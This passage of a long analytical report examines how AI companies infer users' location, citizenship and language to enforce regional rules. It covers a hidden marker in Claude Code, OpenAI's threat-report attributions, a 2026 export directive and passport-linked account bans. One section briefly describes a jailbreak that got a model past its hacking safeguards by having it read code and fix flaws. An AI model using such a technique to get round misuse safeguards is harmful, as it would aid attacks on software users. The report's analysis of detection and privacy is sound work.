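Regional rules give AI companies another reason to check for VPNs. OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* explains that new users must sign up from a supported place, and warns that people who use or offer OpenAI's services in an unsupported country may lose their accounts. If a company checked locations but ignored VPNs, anyone could get around the rule for a few dollars a month. This would be particularly useful to resellers, unauthorised businesses that buy access to a model and sell it on, because they serve many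 customers in unsupported regions. Even someone who thinks the regional rules are too broad can accept that a company which has them must give some attention to VPNs.

These arguments are strongest before a user logs in, when the address may be the only information the company has. A CAPTCHA at that stage delays an innocent person by a few seconds, if it works. After login, the company can look at the account's history, its payments and what the user asks the model to do. It can also set limits by account, so that a thousand households behind one address no longer use up each other's allowance. A ban based mainly on the address is then hard to defend, as the VPN example in the previous section showed.

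Sign-up is harder because an abuser can open hundreds of accounts, so a company has to limit new accounts somehow. A limit per address is easy to apply and fairly effective, but in Lagos or Addis Ababa it also makes strangers on the same mobile network compete for a handful of places. The two detection methods described above could partly fix this, since a company that can recognise CGNAT addresses can allow more sign-ups from each. Cloudflare could offer such labels to its customers, and a large AI company might see enough traffic to make its own. Abusers on those mobile networks would also benefit from the looser limit, and the classifier's most common mistake, taking a VPN for CGNAT, would let in some of the people the limit was meant to stop. Cryptographic tokens that let visitors show they are trusted without revealing who they are might eventually make the address matter less.

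## Time zones and working hours

A VPN changes the IP address that a website sees, but not the clock on the user's computer. Someone in Shanghai who connects through a server in Tokyo usually still has a computer on Shanghai time, works Shanghai hours and writes in Chinese. AI companies have used all these traits to judge where a user really is. The clearest public case involving the clock is a hidden marker that Anthropic put into its programming tool, Claude Code, in the spring of 2026. The best evidence on working hours and language comes from OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned.

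### How the Claude Code marker worked

Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, where it can read files and run commands, and it sends requests to Claude over the internet. Each request includes background for the model, such as a sentence giving the date. On June 30, 2026, the developer Thereallo (2026) showed in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* that the tool sometimes altered this sentence to carry a hidden message. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the discovery to a Reddit user called LegitMichel777.

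The code did nothing unless the user had changed the setting that controls where Claude Code sends its requests. By default, requests go straight to Anthropic. Some companies send them through their own gateway instead, and researchers and hobbyists use similar set-ups to switch between models. Resellers need the setting too, because their customers' requests have to reach the reseller before they reach Claude.

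If requests were going anywhere other than Anthropic, Claude Code checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two time zone names that cover mainland China. If it was, the tool wrote the date as 2026/06/30 instead of 2026-06-30.

The tool also compared the destination with a list of 147 domain names. The list included domains belonging to large Chinese companies, such as Baidu and Alibaba, and to services that look like Claude resellers, such as claude-opus.top. One entry was "cn", so every address ending in .cn matched. The tool also checked whether the server's name contained any of 11 words associated with Chinese AI companies, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot". The results determined which of four nearly identical characters it used as the apostrophe in "Today's date is".

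| Destination of the requests | Apostrophe | Unicode number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, or a server on neither list | ' | U+0027 |
| Server on the domain list | ’ | U+2019 |
| Server with an AI company's keyword in its name | ʼ | U+02BC |
| Server that matches both lists | ʹ | U+02B9 |

Four kinds of apostrophe and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information. A person reading the sentence would hardly notice the difference, but a computer can detect it instantly. Anthropic had also scrambled both lists inside the program, which kept the names out of ordinary text searches but was too simple to stop anyone who studied the code.

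Others soon confirmed the finding. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared published versions and found that the code first appeared in version 2.1.91, released on April 2. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 (Synced) described a report posted on GitHub that found the code in three later versions (*实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词*, 2026).

Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so his analysis shows what the tool wrote but not what Anthropic received. The marked sentence went first to whatever server the user had chosen, and Anthropic would see it only if that server passed it on unchanged. A user who pointed Claude Code at DeepSeek's own server would have sent the marker to DeepSeek. If a reseller passed a request on, the request would normally reach Anthropic under an account the reseller controlled. The marker could therefore help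 Anthropic find resellers' accounts, even if it never learned who their customers were.

### Who carried the marker

The users in this table are invented, but their marks follow from the published code.

| User | Time zone | Destination | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student in Beijing with a VPN | Asia/Shanghai | Anthropic | None |
| Engineer in Munich | Europe/Berlin | Employer's gateway | None |
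| The same engineer on a trip to Shanghai | Asia/Shanghai | Employer's gateway | Date |
| Developer in Taipei | Asia/Taipei | Employer's gateway | None |
| Researcher in Berlin | Europe/Berlin | Partner university's gateway, ending in .cn | Apostrophe (’) |
| Reseller's customer in Berlin | Europe/Berlin | claude-opus.top | Apostrophe (’) |
| Customer of a careful reseller | Asia/Singapore | New address on neither list | None |

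The engineer gets a mark because their laptop changes its time zone automatically when they travel. Someone who lives in Munich but sets their computer to Chinese time, perhaps to work with colleagues in Shanghai, would get the same mark if they also used a gateway. So would a business with an office in China, although the regional rules in the next section may already bar its staff there from using Claude.

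The marker gave the researcher and the reseller's customer identical apostrophes, which is a serious flaw in the design. A request sent to a known reseller is close to direct evidence of resale, while an address ending in .cn shows only that somebody registered a Chinese domain name. Anthropic would have needed other evidence to tell the two apart. The keyword list could also misfire. "Minimax" is the name of a Chinese AI company but also a standard term in game theory, and a university server with that name would have triggered the check.

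The marker also missed many people whom Anthropic's regional rules exclude. Many Chinese developers use Claude with foreign phone numbers and payment cards, according to The Decoder. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes academics and engineers in China who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Those who used a VPN and kept the default setting got no mark, because the code didn't check the user's IP address or look for a VPN.

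The Asia/Urumqi time zone is named after the main city of Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government watches closely and has detained in large numbers. China's only official time is Beijing time, which most Han Chinese in Xinjiang use, but many Uyghurs keep an unofficial local time two hours behind it. A computer set to Asia/Urumqi is therefore a weak sign of its owner's ethnicity. Anthropic probably included the zone just to cover the whole country, and the marker did not distinguish it from Shanghai. But including it shows how a check aimed at resellers and rival companies can also catch people whom the Chinese state persecutes.

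No public evidence shows that Anthropic banned anyone because of the marker alone. Suspicion that it had arose because the marker was discovered during a wave of bans in China. A blogger wrote on the Chinese news site Huxiu that Anthropic had closed nearly all accounts in the country, including one of the blogger's own two (*Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机*, 2026). A summary above the article presents the marker as one way Anthropic identified those accounts. The timing suggests a link, but the marker cannot explain bans on people who used Claude only on the website or left Claude Code on its default setting.

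### Anthropic's explanation and two objections

Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code, called the marker "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He added that the team had since built stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the code for a while, and would remove it in the next day's release. The March date presumably refers to work that began before the April release.

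屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, pointed out that Anthropic neither disputed the technical findings nor explained why it had kept the check secret. A week after the discovery, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had moved quickly to remove the code but had not published a detailed account of it. Malwarebytes also suggested that American export controls announced on June 12 might have prompted the marker, but the marker was more than two months old by then.

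The stated purpose is plausible because the lists consist largely of resellers and Chinese AI companies, and Anthropic had problems with both. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign between April 22 and June 5. The marker was in use throughout that period, but no public evidence shows whether it helped uncover the campaign.

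Critics objected to the secrecy above all. LegitMichel777 called the hidden transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust". Developers let Claude Code read their files and run commands on the understanding that they know roughly what it does, so the secrecy mattered to them even though the amount of information was tiny and the same background text could include the user's email address in plain words. Thereallo argued that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a labelled, documented field, and that hiding it made the company's other privacy promises harder to believe. Schmalbach thought "spyware" went too far and preferred "covert route fingerprinting".

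The other objection is that the marker was nearly useless against skilled abusers. They could change the computer's time zone, move to a new domain name or edit the program, and a reseller could correct the sentence as it passed through. Thereallo concluded that the check mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things".

These objections are in some tension. A check this easy to evade is useful only while its targets don't know about it, and the documented field that Thereallo wanted would have told resellers what to fix. The marker may have worked quite well for three months, because resellers who hadn't noticed it had no reason to evade it. That makes it a reasonable way to estimate how much traffic passes through resellers, or to decide which accounts to investigate first.

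The secrecy was still a mistake. Schmalbach suggested that Anthropic could have disclosed that requests may include information about their route, without publishing the lists. Disclosure would have made the marker less useful, since careful resellers would have looked for it. But someone was always likely to find the marker, because anyone can take apart a program that runs on their own computer. When that happened, Anthropic lost both the signal and some of its users' trust.

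Some of the reaction went further than the evidence. An Alibaba insider confirmed to Caixin that the company would bar employees from using Anthropic's tools from July 10, citing the risk of a backdoor (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026). Chinese authorities then told users to uninstall Claude Code (Hale, *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*, 2026). A backdoor normally means a hidden way into a system, but the published code only sent three bits out. Anthropic had also just accused Alibaba of distillation, so the company had other reasons to drop the tools.

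### Hours and language in OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI's records show when each account is active, so it can learn something about a user's daily schedule without reading the computer's clock. Since February 2024 it has published reports on covert influence campaigns, scams and hacking groups that used ChatGPT. Several of these reports cite working hours and the language of users' prompts as signs of where the users were.

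OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) describes a banned group of accounts that wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and kept to mainland Chinese business hours. OpenAI concluded that they "likely originated in China". But the accounts' requests were much more incriminating. They used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that would search social media for calls to protest in the West, and to proofread claims that the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. One account used it to debug code that seemed to belong to the tool.

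OpenAI could not verify the claims about embassies, but its policies forbid this kind of surveillance wherever the user lives. The operators had therefore broken the rules even if OpenAI was wrong that they were in China. Their working hours and language helped OpenAI infer their location, but the evidence of what they had done came from the pitches and the code.

In other cases, the hours add almost nothing to the evidence from outside ChatGPT. The full February report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), describes accounts that also prompted in Chinese during mainland business hours and used ChatGPT to write Spanish articles attacking the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles, often on the same day. Nearly all of them credited the same person, and some linked that person to a company in China. An October report, OpenAI's *Disrupting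 malicious uses of AI* (2025), includes similarly strong evidence about a hacking group that used Chinese. Someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

The weakest of these cases is "Silver Lining Playbook", from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). A small set of accounts prompted in Chinese, used VPNs and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. They drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations for a company supposedly in Hong Kong. OpenAI thought the emails resembled a foreign intelligence service's approach to a possible source, and one account also asked how to install face-swapping software. But OpenAI acknowledged that some requests looked like ordinary recruitment or software installation, and it could not tell whether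 anyone had sent the emails.

In that case, OpenAI also took the accounts' use of Simplified characters as a sign that the operators were in mainland China, where those characters are standard, because Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. This is some evidence, but many people from the mainland live and work in Hong Kong, and people in Singapore and Malaysia also write Simplified characters. The sign can be noisy even for accounts that OpenAI attributes to China. In the June 2025 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI attributed another group of accounts to China, again citing Chinese prompts and business hours, but the only Chinese text on the website of that group's fake consulting firm was in Traditional characters.

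OpenAI is sometimes more cautious. The October 2025 report describes people who prompted in Korean, were active in the UTC+8 and UTC+9 time zones, and sought help with malicious software. This fitted what security researchers know about North Korean hackers, and the activity overlapped with a campaign that an outside security company had documented. OpenAI still declined to say who they were. That was sensible, because South Korea is also in UTC+9, and tens of millions of people there speak Korean and keep the same hours.

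Language can also be a misleading sign of a user's location. The February 2026 report describes a campaign to defend an alleged cult leader, a Russian man arrested in Argentina. Most of the users wrote in Russian, but OpenAI traced the activity to Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay, Argentina and Kazakhstan. In another case, an account that likely originated in Russia wrote mostly in English.

Operators can also change their hours. The June 2025 report describes a Chinese influence campaign whose operators asked ChatGPT for the best times to post to an American audience. Meta had pointed out in 2022 that the same group usually posted during the Chinese working day, and OpenAI suggested that the request might mean the group was adapting. Scheduled posting is easy to automate, though, so the operators could change their posting times without changing when they used ChatGPT.

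OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), the most recent of the detailed reports, cites Simplified Chinese and VPNs but not business hours. Its best evidence is the internal work reports that users asked ChatGPT to write or polish. One group also described its social media accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI still could not establish which institution that group worked for.

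### Why the same signs can be weak or strong

Working hours give only a rough indication of location. The UTC+8 time zone covers China, but also Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia. Nine to five in Beijing is also 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. in California in summer, so a Chinese student there who does homework late at night looks a lot like an office worker in Beijing. Pauses in activity for weekends, lunch breaks and public holidays would help to tell the two apart, but OpenAI's case studies don't include charts of activity.

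Someone who writes in Chinese is already more likely than most users to be awake during the Chinese working day, so activity during those hours adds less evidence than it would if language and hours were independent.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot has 1,000 accounts working for covert operations in China and 2 million legitimate users who write in Chinese. Of the 1,000 operators, 900 write in Chinese, and 720 of those also keep mainland business hours, as do 1.2 million (60%) of the legitimate users. If investigators looked at everyone who wrote in Chinese, about one account in 2,200 would belong to an operator. Adding business hours would raise that to about one in 1,700, which is still far too low to be useful.

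Suppose the investigators start with behaviour instead. They find 200 accounts whose text matches comments from fake profiles attacking a Chinese dissident. Half of these accounts are in China. If 72% of the accounts in China and 5% of the others have both signs, then 72 of the 77 accounts with both signs are in China, or about 94%. The investigators are now using the same signs to work out where proven abusers are, rather than to find abusers among millions of users.

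OpenAI's October 2025 report says that many requests fall into a "gray zone" between innocent and abusive use, so the company looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. That is the right principle, but a pattern made up mostly of hours of activity, language and VPN use would still be a poor reason for a ban.

### What the reports leave out about error

None of these case studies includes an error rate. OpenAI is often careful to acknowledge uncertainty with words like "likely" and "possibly", but it does not say how many accounts it investigated and cleared, or how often it later changed its mind about a country. Readers see only the cases that OpenAI found convincing enough to publish, so they cannot judge how often its methods are wrong.

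The reports also seldom explain how an investigation started. A few investigations began with tips from Meta or another company, which is reassuring because those tips were based on evidence from outside ChatGPT. In "Peer Review" and "Silver Lining Playbook", OpenAI does not say what first drew its attention. Nothing in the reports shows that working hours or language helped to select accounts for review, but if they did, investigators might have looked through the conversations of many innocent Chinese speakers, and nobody outside the company would know.

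In October 2025, OpenAI revised its estimate of how far a Russian campaign had spread, after French government researchers and others showed that the campaign's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. Outsiders could check that estimate because the websites were public, but they cannot check an attribution based on private chats and login times in the same way.

Some of the people most at risk of being wrongly flagged are the ones these operations target. The October 2025 report describes a user, likely connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs the authorities considered high-risk. A Uyghur activist in China who documents that kind of surveillance might also write in Chinese, connect through a VPN, work during the Chinese day and ask ChatGPT about the same subject. A reviewer could not tell the two apart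 by language, hours or VPN use, and would have to read what each was trying to do.

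## Nationality and passports

Working hours, language and a computer's clock all give rough evidence of where someone is. A passport gives firm evidence of citizenship, but millions of people live outside their country of citizenship, and some of them have fled it. The difference between location and citizenship mattered in two events at Anthropic in 2026. In June, the US government told the company to cut off every user who was a foreign national, and Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. In October, people who had shown the company a Russian passport complained that they lost their accounts immediately afterward, although Anthropic's published rules don't mention citizenship.

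### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). They share the same underlying model. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse such as hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a smaller group, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

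On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government ordering it to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. They can apply even within the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner there can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

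The letter did not say what the danger was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, but that it had received only verbal evidence of this. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the problem sound small, said the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities in a demonstration it reviewed, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

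Even if the jailbreak was serious, excluding non-Americans was an odd way to contain it. A prompt that gets past the safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a foreign intelligence service can hire an American or use a stolen account. The government was concerned that hostile actors would exploit the model, and American citizens are presumably less likely than other users to work for a hostile state. But nearly everyone the order excluded was harmless. Dean Ball, a policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, objected that it covered Britain and "every other non-American on Earth", as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

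Others suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which had already fallen out with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Another possibility is that officials wanted to stop a model quickly and used export law to do it. Because export law is about foreigners, the order would have been too, whatever officials thought the risk was.

### Why Anthropic shut the models off for everyone

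Anthropic disabled the models for all customers "to ensure compliance", although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic did not explain why it couldn't cut off only the foreign nationals, but it probably didn't know which users they were.

An AI service usually sees a network address, a payment card and perhaps a phone number. The card and the number show only the country where they were issued. A French engineer who has lived in San Francisco for years probably has an American address, card and number, while an American student in Paris may have French ones.

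If Anthropic had kept the models running only for American IP addresses, foreign nationals living in the United States would still have had access. They make up roughly 7% of the population, so if they used Claude as often as everyone else, a million users with American addresses would include about 70,000 of them. The order made no allowance for error, so a signal that was right 93% of the time would not have satisfied it, though that accuracy would be excellent for most purposes. The filter would also have cut off Americans abroad and let in foreigners who used an American VPN server.

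American export rules normally treat permanent residents and recognised refugees like citizens. If the directive did the same, the 70,000 might fall by about half, but Anthropic would also have needed to know its users' immigration status. Anthropic's statement does not mention such an exception.

Asking for documents would not have solved the problem that evening. Anthropic had begun checking identities two months earlier, but only for a small number of users, and it said the order affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also accepts driving licences, which American states issue to foreigners as well as citizens, so some users who had already verified their identity would not have shown that they were American.

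Business customers were even harder to screen, because a company may connect Claude to an internal tool used by thousands of employees, and Anthropic sees only the company, not the person typing. Greenberg Traurig warned that foreign staff or contractors might reach the models indirectly, through sales software or an automated agent, and advised companies to find out which of their people had access. If the order had lasted, many employers would have had to start recording the nationality of anyone who used such a tool.

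### How the controls ended

The government first relaxed the controls in late June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to start restoring access the next day, in an announcement reproduced by Willison (2026). Most users had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

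Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It also added a cybersecurity classifier. These measures address the weakness that apparently prompted the order, and they apply regardless of a user's citizenship, so they also cover American hackers.

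### Location, residence, citizenship and ownership

Anthropic's own regional rules work differently from the directive. They start from a list of countries where the company offers Claude, which leaves out Russia and China. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) sets out whom the rules exclude:

- anyone who is physically in a country that is not on the list
- businesses registered in such a country, along with their staff anywhere in the world
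- businesses that people or organisations from such countries control, directly or through other companies

Anthropic announced the ownership rule in September 2025. It covered businesses more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, "regardless of where they operate", as RTÉ reported.

In November 2026, Russian news outlets reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies abroad. Meduza found that the restriction was not new and that the lists of supported countries from May and November were identical. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the November wording as a clarification.

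Location is where a person currently is, and residence is where they live. A tourist changes location for a week. An emigrant changes both location and residence, but may keep their old citizenship for years or for life. Ownership means who owns a person's employer, which the employee may not know. The invented people in this table show how differently the two sets of rules work.

| Person | Location | Citizenship | Anthropic's regional rules | June directive |
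|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant on a trip to Moscow | Russia | American | Excluded during the trip | Allowed |
| Moscow student on holiday in Paris | France | Russian | Allowed during the holiday | Excluded |
| Exile with a job at a local firm | New Zealand | Russian | Allowed | Excluded |
| Remote employee of a Moscow bank | Georgia | Russian | Excluded | Excluded |
| Researcher at Anthropic | United States | British | Allowed | Excluded |
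| Employee of a Chinese-owned factory | United States | American | Excluded at work | Allowed |

An exile living in New Zealand can meet every published condition for using Claude. So can a student abroad, until they return home to a country where Claude isn't available. Anthropic's rules don't include a citizenship test, the only condition that would exclude them.

Each test also needs different evidence. A network address is fair evidence of location, unless the user has a VPN. A residence permit or rental contract is good evidence of residence, and a passport is nearly conclusive evidence of citizenship. None of these is much help in finding out who owns the user's employer. Anthropic asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, which establish where a company is registered but don't by themselves show that a subsidiary in Singapore has a Chinese parent company.

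The ownership rule is also ambiguous. Meduza describes it as covering owners "from" unsupported regions, while EconoTimes describes owners who are "there". If two Russian exiles start a software company in Berlin, their company can't use Claude under Meduza's wording but can under EconoTimes's.

### What the identity check collects

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, using the firm Persona to collect an ID and sometimes a selfie. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the data can include an image of the document, details printed on it such as its number and the holder's date of birth, and an image of the user, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that the July 2026 version of the policy lists facial geometry templates, which are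 measurements of a face that software can compare with other photographs.

Persona keeps the ID and the selfie. Anthropic says it does not copy or store the images, but its staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. As the data controller, Anthropic decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps it.

Anthropic's help page does not say how long the data is kept. An earlier version said that Persona had to delete it within limits set by Anthropic and the law, but did not state the limits. The current version omits that sentence and refers to "fraud prevention partners" in places where the earlier one named only Persona. The contracts may not have changed, but users now have less information about what happens to their passport data.

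The triggers for a check are similarly vague. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic had not listed the features that require one. Unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can also trigger a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company uses identity verification, among other systems, against unauthorised access.

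Anthropic's promise to "only use your verification data to confirm who you are" is hard to interpret. The same help page says that the checks also help enforce the company's usage policies. If Anthropic treats the nationality on a passport as evidence that the holder is in the wrong country, it is using the document for more than confirming a name.

### The bans that followed Russian passports

Two waves of complaints reached the press in October 2026. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports that the first began on October 1, from users in Russia whose Claude accounts had been blocked. Anthropic's letters to them cited suspicious signals. One user had paid $200 a month for more than a year, and another ran e-commerce at Yandex, a large Russian technology company. Anthropic's rules exclude people in Russia and employees of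 Russian companies anywhere, so these bans may well have been correct by the company's own standard.

The second wave of bans is more troubling. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described users who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport to Persona. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He used Claude for work, and Anthropic banned him without explanation two days after charging him for his subscription.

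People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic said that its automated systems had found "a large number of signals associated with your account" and that staff had confirmed the finding. The letter did not name the signals or the rule he had broken. Another user could export old chats but not send new messages, and lost an appeal.

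The timing suggests that the passports caused the bans but doesn't prove it. Anthropic does not check everyone, so the people it asked for documents may already have looked suspicious, perhaps because they had once logged in from Moscow, paid with a relative's card or used a VPN. The company might have banned them whatever document they uploaded. People whose Russian passports caused no trouble also had little reason to post about it. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible, and noted that nobody had authenticated the letter.

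Chinese users' experience suggests that Anthropic has no simple rule against passports from unsupported countries. Some passed the check with a Chinese passport and kept their accounts, according to Meduza and EconoTimes. Others passed but later lost access, including one who reported being approved on October 31, checked again on November 12 and then banned. Anthropic may treat Russian passports more strictly than Chinese ones, or it may weigh a passport together with other evidence, but there are too few cases to tell which.

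A third possibility is that Anthropic treats the passport as evidence of location unless the user can show that they live elsewhere. Meduza reported that the bans affected people who had left Russia but had no residence permit in another country, as is the case for many recent emigrants. Georgia, for instance, has let Russians stay for up to a year without a visa, so a Russian can legally live in Tbilisi for months with only a passport and a rental contract.

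If this is what Anthropic does, it is a poor test. Suppose that 5,500 people with Russian passports use Claude from Georgian addresses. Of these, 5,000 live in Georgia, and 500 are in Russia and use a VPN server in Georgia. Banning all of them would produce ten wrong bans for every right one. Even if there were 5,000 VPN users in Russia, half the bans would be wrong. The passport cannot separate the two groups because everyone in both has a Russian one. A local bank card, a rental contract or a Georgian phone number would be more useful.

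Anthropic had not publicly addressed the complaints by October 30, according to Tech Times UK. By November 12, the company had released no totals for identity checks or the bans that followed them. The policy that took effect that day was published on October 8, three weeks before the reports about passports, so it was not a response to them.

### The case for excluding countries and their companies

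Companies have serious reasons to restrict access from some countries. A business can face penalties under American sanctions for serving a forbidden customer by mistake, so a cautious company will turn away some customers it could legally serve. Sanctions lists also name particular people, and an AI company needs a customer's real name to check those lists. This is a good reason to ask some users who they are, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone with a Russian passport, because sanctions on Russia mostly apply to listed people and businesses, or to people who are in Russia.

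The ownership rule has a stronger case. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can force companies under their control to share data and work with intelligence agencies. Such a company could also use Claude for distillation. If access depended only on location, it could keep using Claude by opening an office abroad.

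There is evidence of this danger. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, described reports that ByteDance and Ant Group had used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) cited the Financial Times on workarounds at Ant for accessing Claude Code. Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of a large distillation campaign (see the previous section). Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) said that state media outlets and government propaganda offices had used Claude for covert influence, running networks of fake accounts and invented news sites.

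The ownership rule still excludes many harmless people, such as an office worker whose employer has a Chinese parent company. But it targets organisations that a government can direct, and those organisations have the money and staff to copy a model. The worker loses Claude only for that job and can still use a personal account at home.

A passport test is much harder to defend. The best argument for it is that a government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, especially through relatives still at home. Chinese law also requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. So citizenship has some bearing on the risk. But the share of Russian or Chinese citizens abroad who copy AI models for their government must be tiny, and a passport can't distinguish them from the rest.

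Serious abusers can also avoid the test fairly easily. If Anthropic asks a reseller for ID, the reseller needs only one person with an acceptable passport, and its customers never have to show theirs. OpenAI instead has required approval since November 20 for outside services that connect users directly to its models, and these services must investigate suspected violations. This will miss resellers who hide what they are doing, but it doesn't require anyone to guess a user's loyalties from a passport.

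### What a passport check costs an exile

People who flee a government usually keep its passport for years because getting a new citizenship takes a long time. Renewing the old passport can be dangerous. Belarus stopped renewing passports at its consulates in 2023, so Belarusian exiles must either go home and risk arrest or let their passports expire, and Anthropic does not accept expired documents.

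Meduza is a Russian news outlet in exile that uses an AI model to help translate its articles into English. The Russian government has outlawed it, so people who work with it risk prosecution in Russia. A rule that treated Russian passports as a sign of Russian state influence would exclude the kind of journalists the Russian government is trying to silence.

A local driving licence could help some exiles. Anthropic accepts licences from most countries, and a local one is better evidence of residence than a foreign passport. But someone who arrived recently or doesn't drive may not have one. If the passport triggers the bans, two exiles in the same city with the same history could get different results because only one of them has a licence.

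Losing access to a chatbot disrupts an exile's work, but a leak of their identity documents may do them much more harm. Before the identity check, an account might contain only an email address, a VPN server's address and conversations, and someone who stole those records would still have to work out whose they were. After the check, the account also contains a legal name, date of birth, passport number and photograph. The passport number identifies one person in the issuing government's files, and the name may lead to parents or siblings who still live in that country.

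The face scan adds a different danger because people can't replace their face the way they can replace a passport or password. A government that obtained the image could compare it with protest photographs or border camera pictures years after the person closed the account.

Keeping the documents at Persona and the conversations at Anthropic gives some protection, because a thief who broke into only one company would not get both. But Anthropic's staff can look up the verification records, so a stolen staff login or a dishonest employee might expose which documents belong with which conversations. Anthropic also says it will share the data when a valid legal process requires it. A Russian court probably could not get the data from an American company this way, so theft seems the greater risk for a Russian exile.

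Nothing suggests that anyone has stolen documents from Claude's identity checks. Biometric Update mentioned a recent controversy over Persona and the chat service Discord, and Gadget Review reported that users were worried about an earlier exposure of ID images in another setting. These reports are reasons to be careful about how long Persona keeps Claude users' documents.

The order of events makes the October complaints worse, because the man in New Zealand handed over his passport hoping to keep his account and lost the account anyway. Anthropic's help page does not specify whether Persona deletes a document sooner if a ban follows. Anthropic could avoid much of this harm by telling users, before they upload anything, whether a passport from an unsupported country is enough and what proof of residence it would accept instead. Some resellers would use that information to prepare better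 documents. But Anthropic's rules depend on where a person is and whom they work for, and an honest exile could then give that information without first handing over a passport that may count against them. A later section covers ways to prove such facts without revealing a name.

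## Language and dialect

Language can be a deliberate signal in misuse detection, as an address or a passport is. OpenAI, for example, treats Chinese prompts as evidence of where an account's users are. Language can also affect detection less deliberately, because classifiers learn from examples which words tend to accompany harm. If most of those examples are in standard English, a classifier can react to how someone writes a request as well as to what the request is for.

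Filters block some speakers' harmless requests. In other languages and dialects, they let harmful requests through more easily, so speakers get less protection from the scams, threats and false news that other people produce with AI models.

### How a classifier comes to judge form

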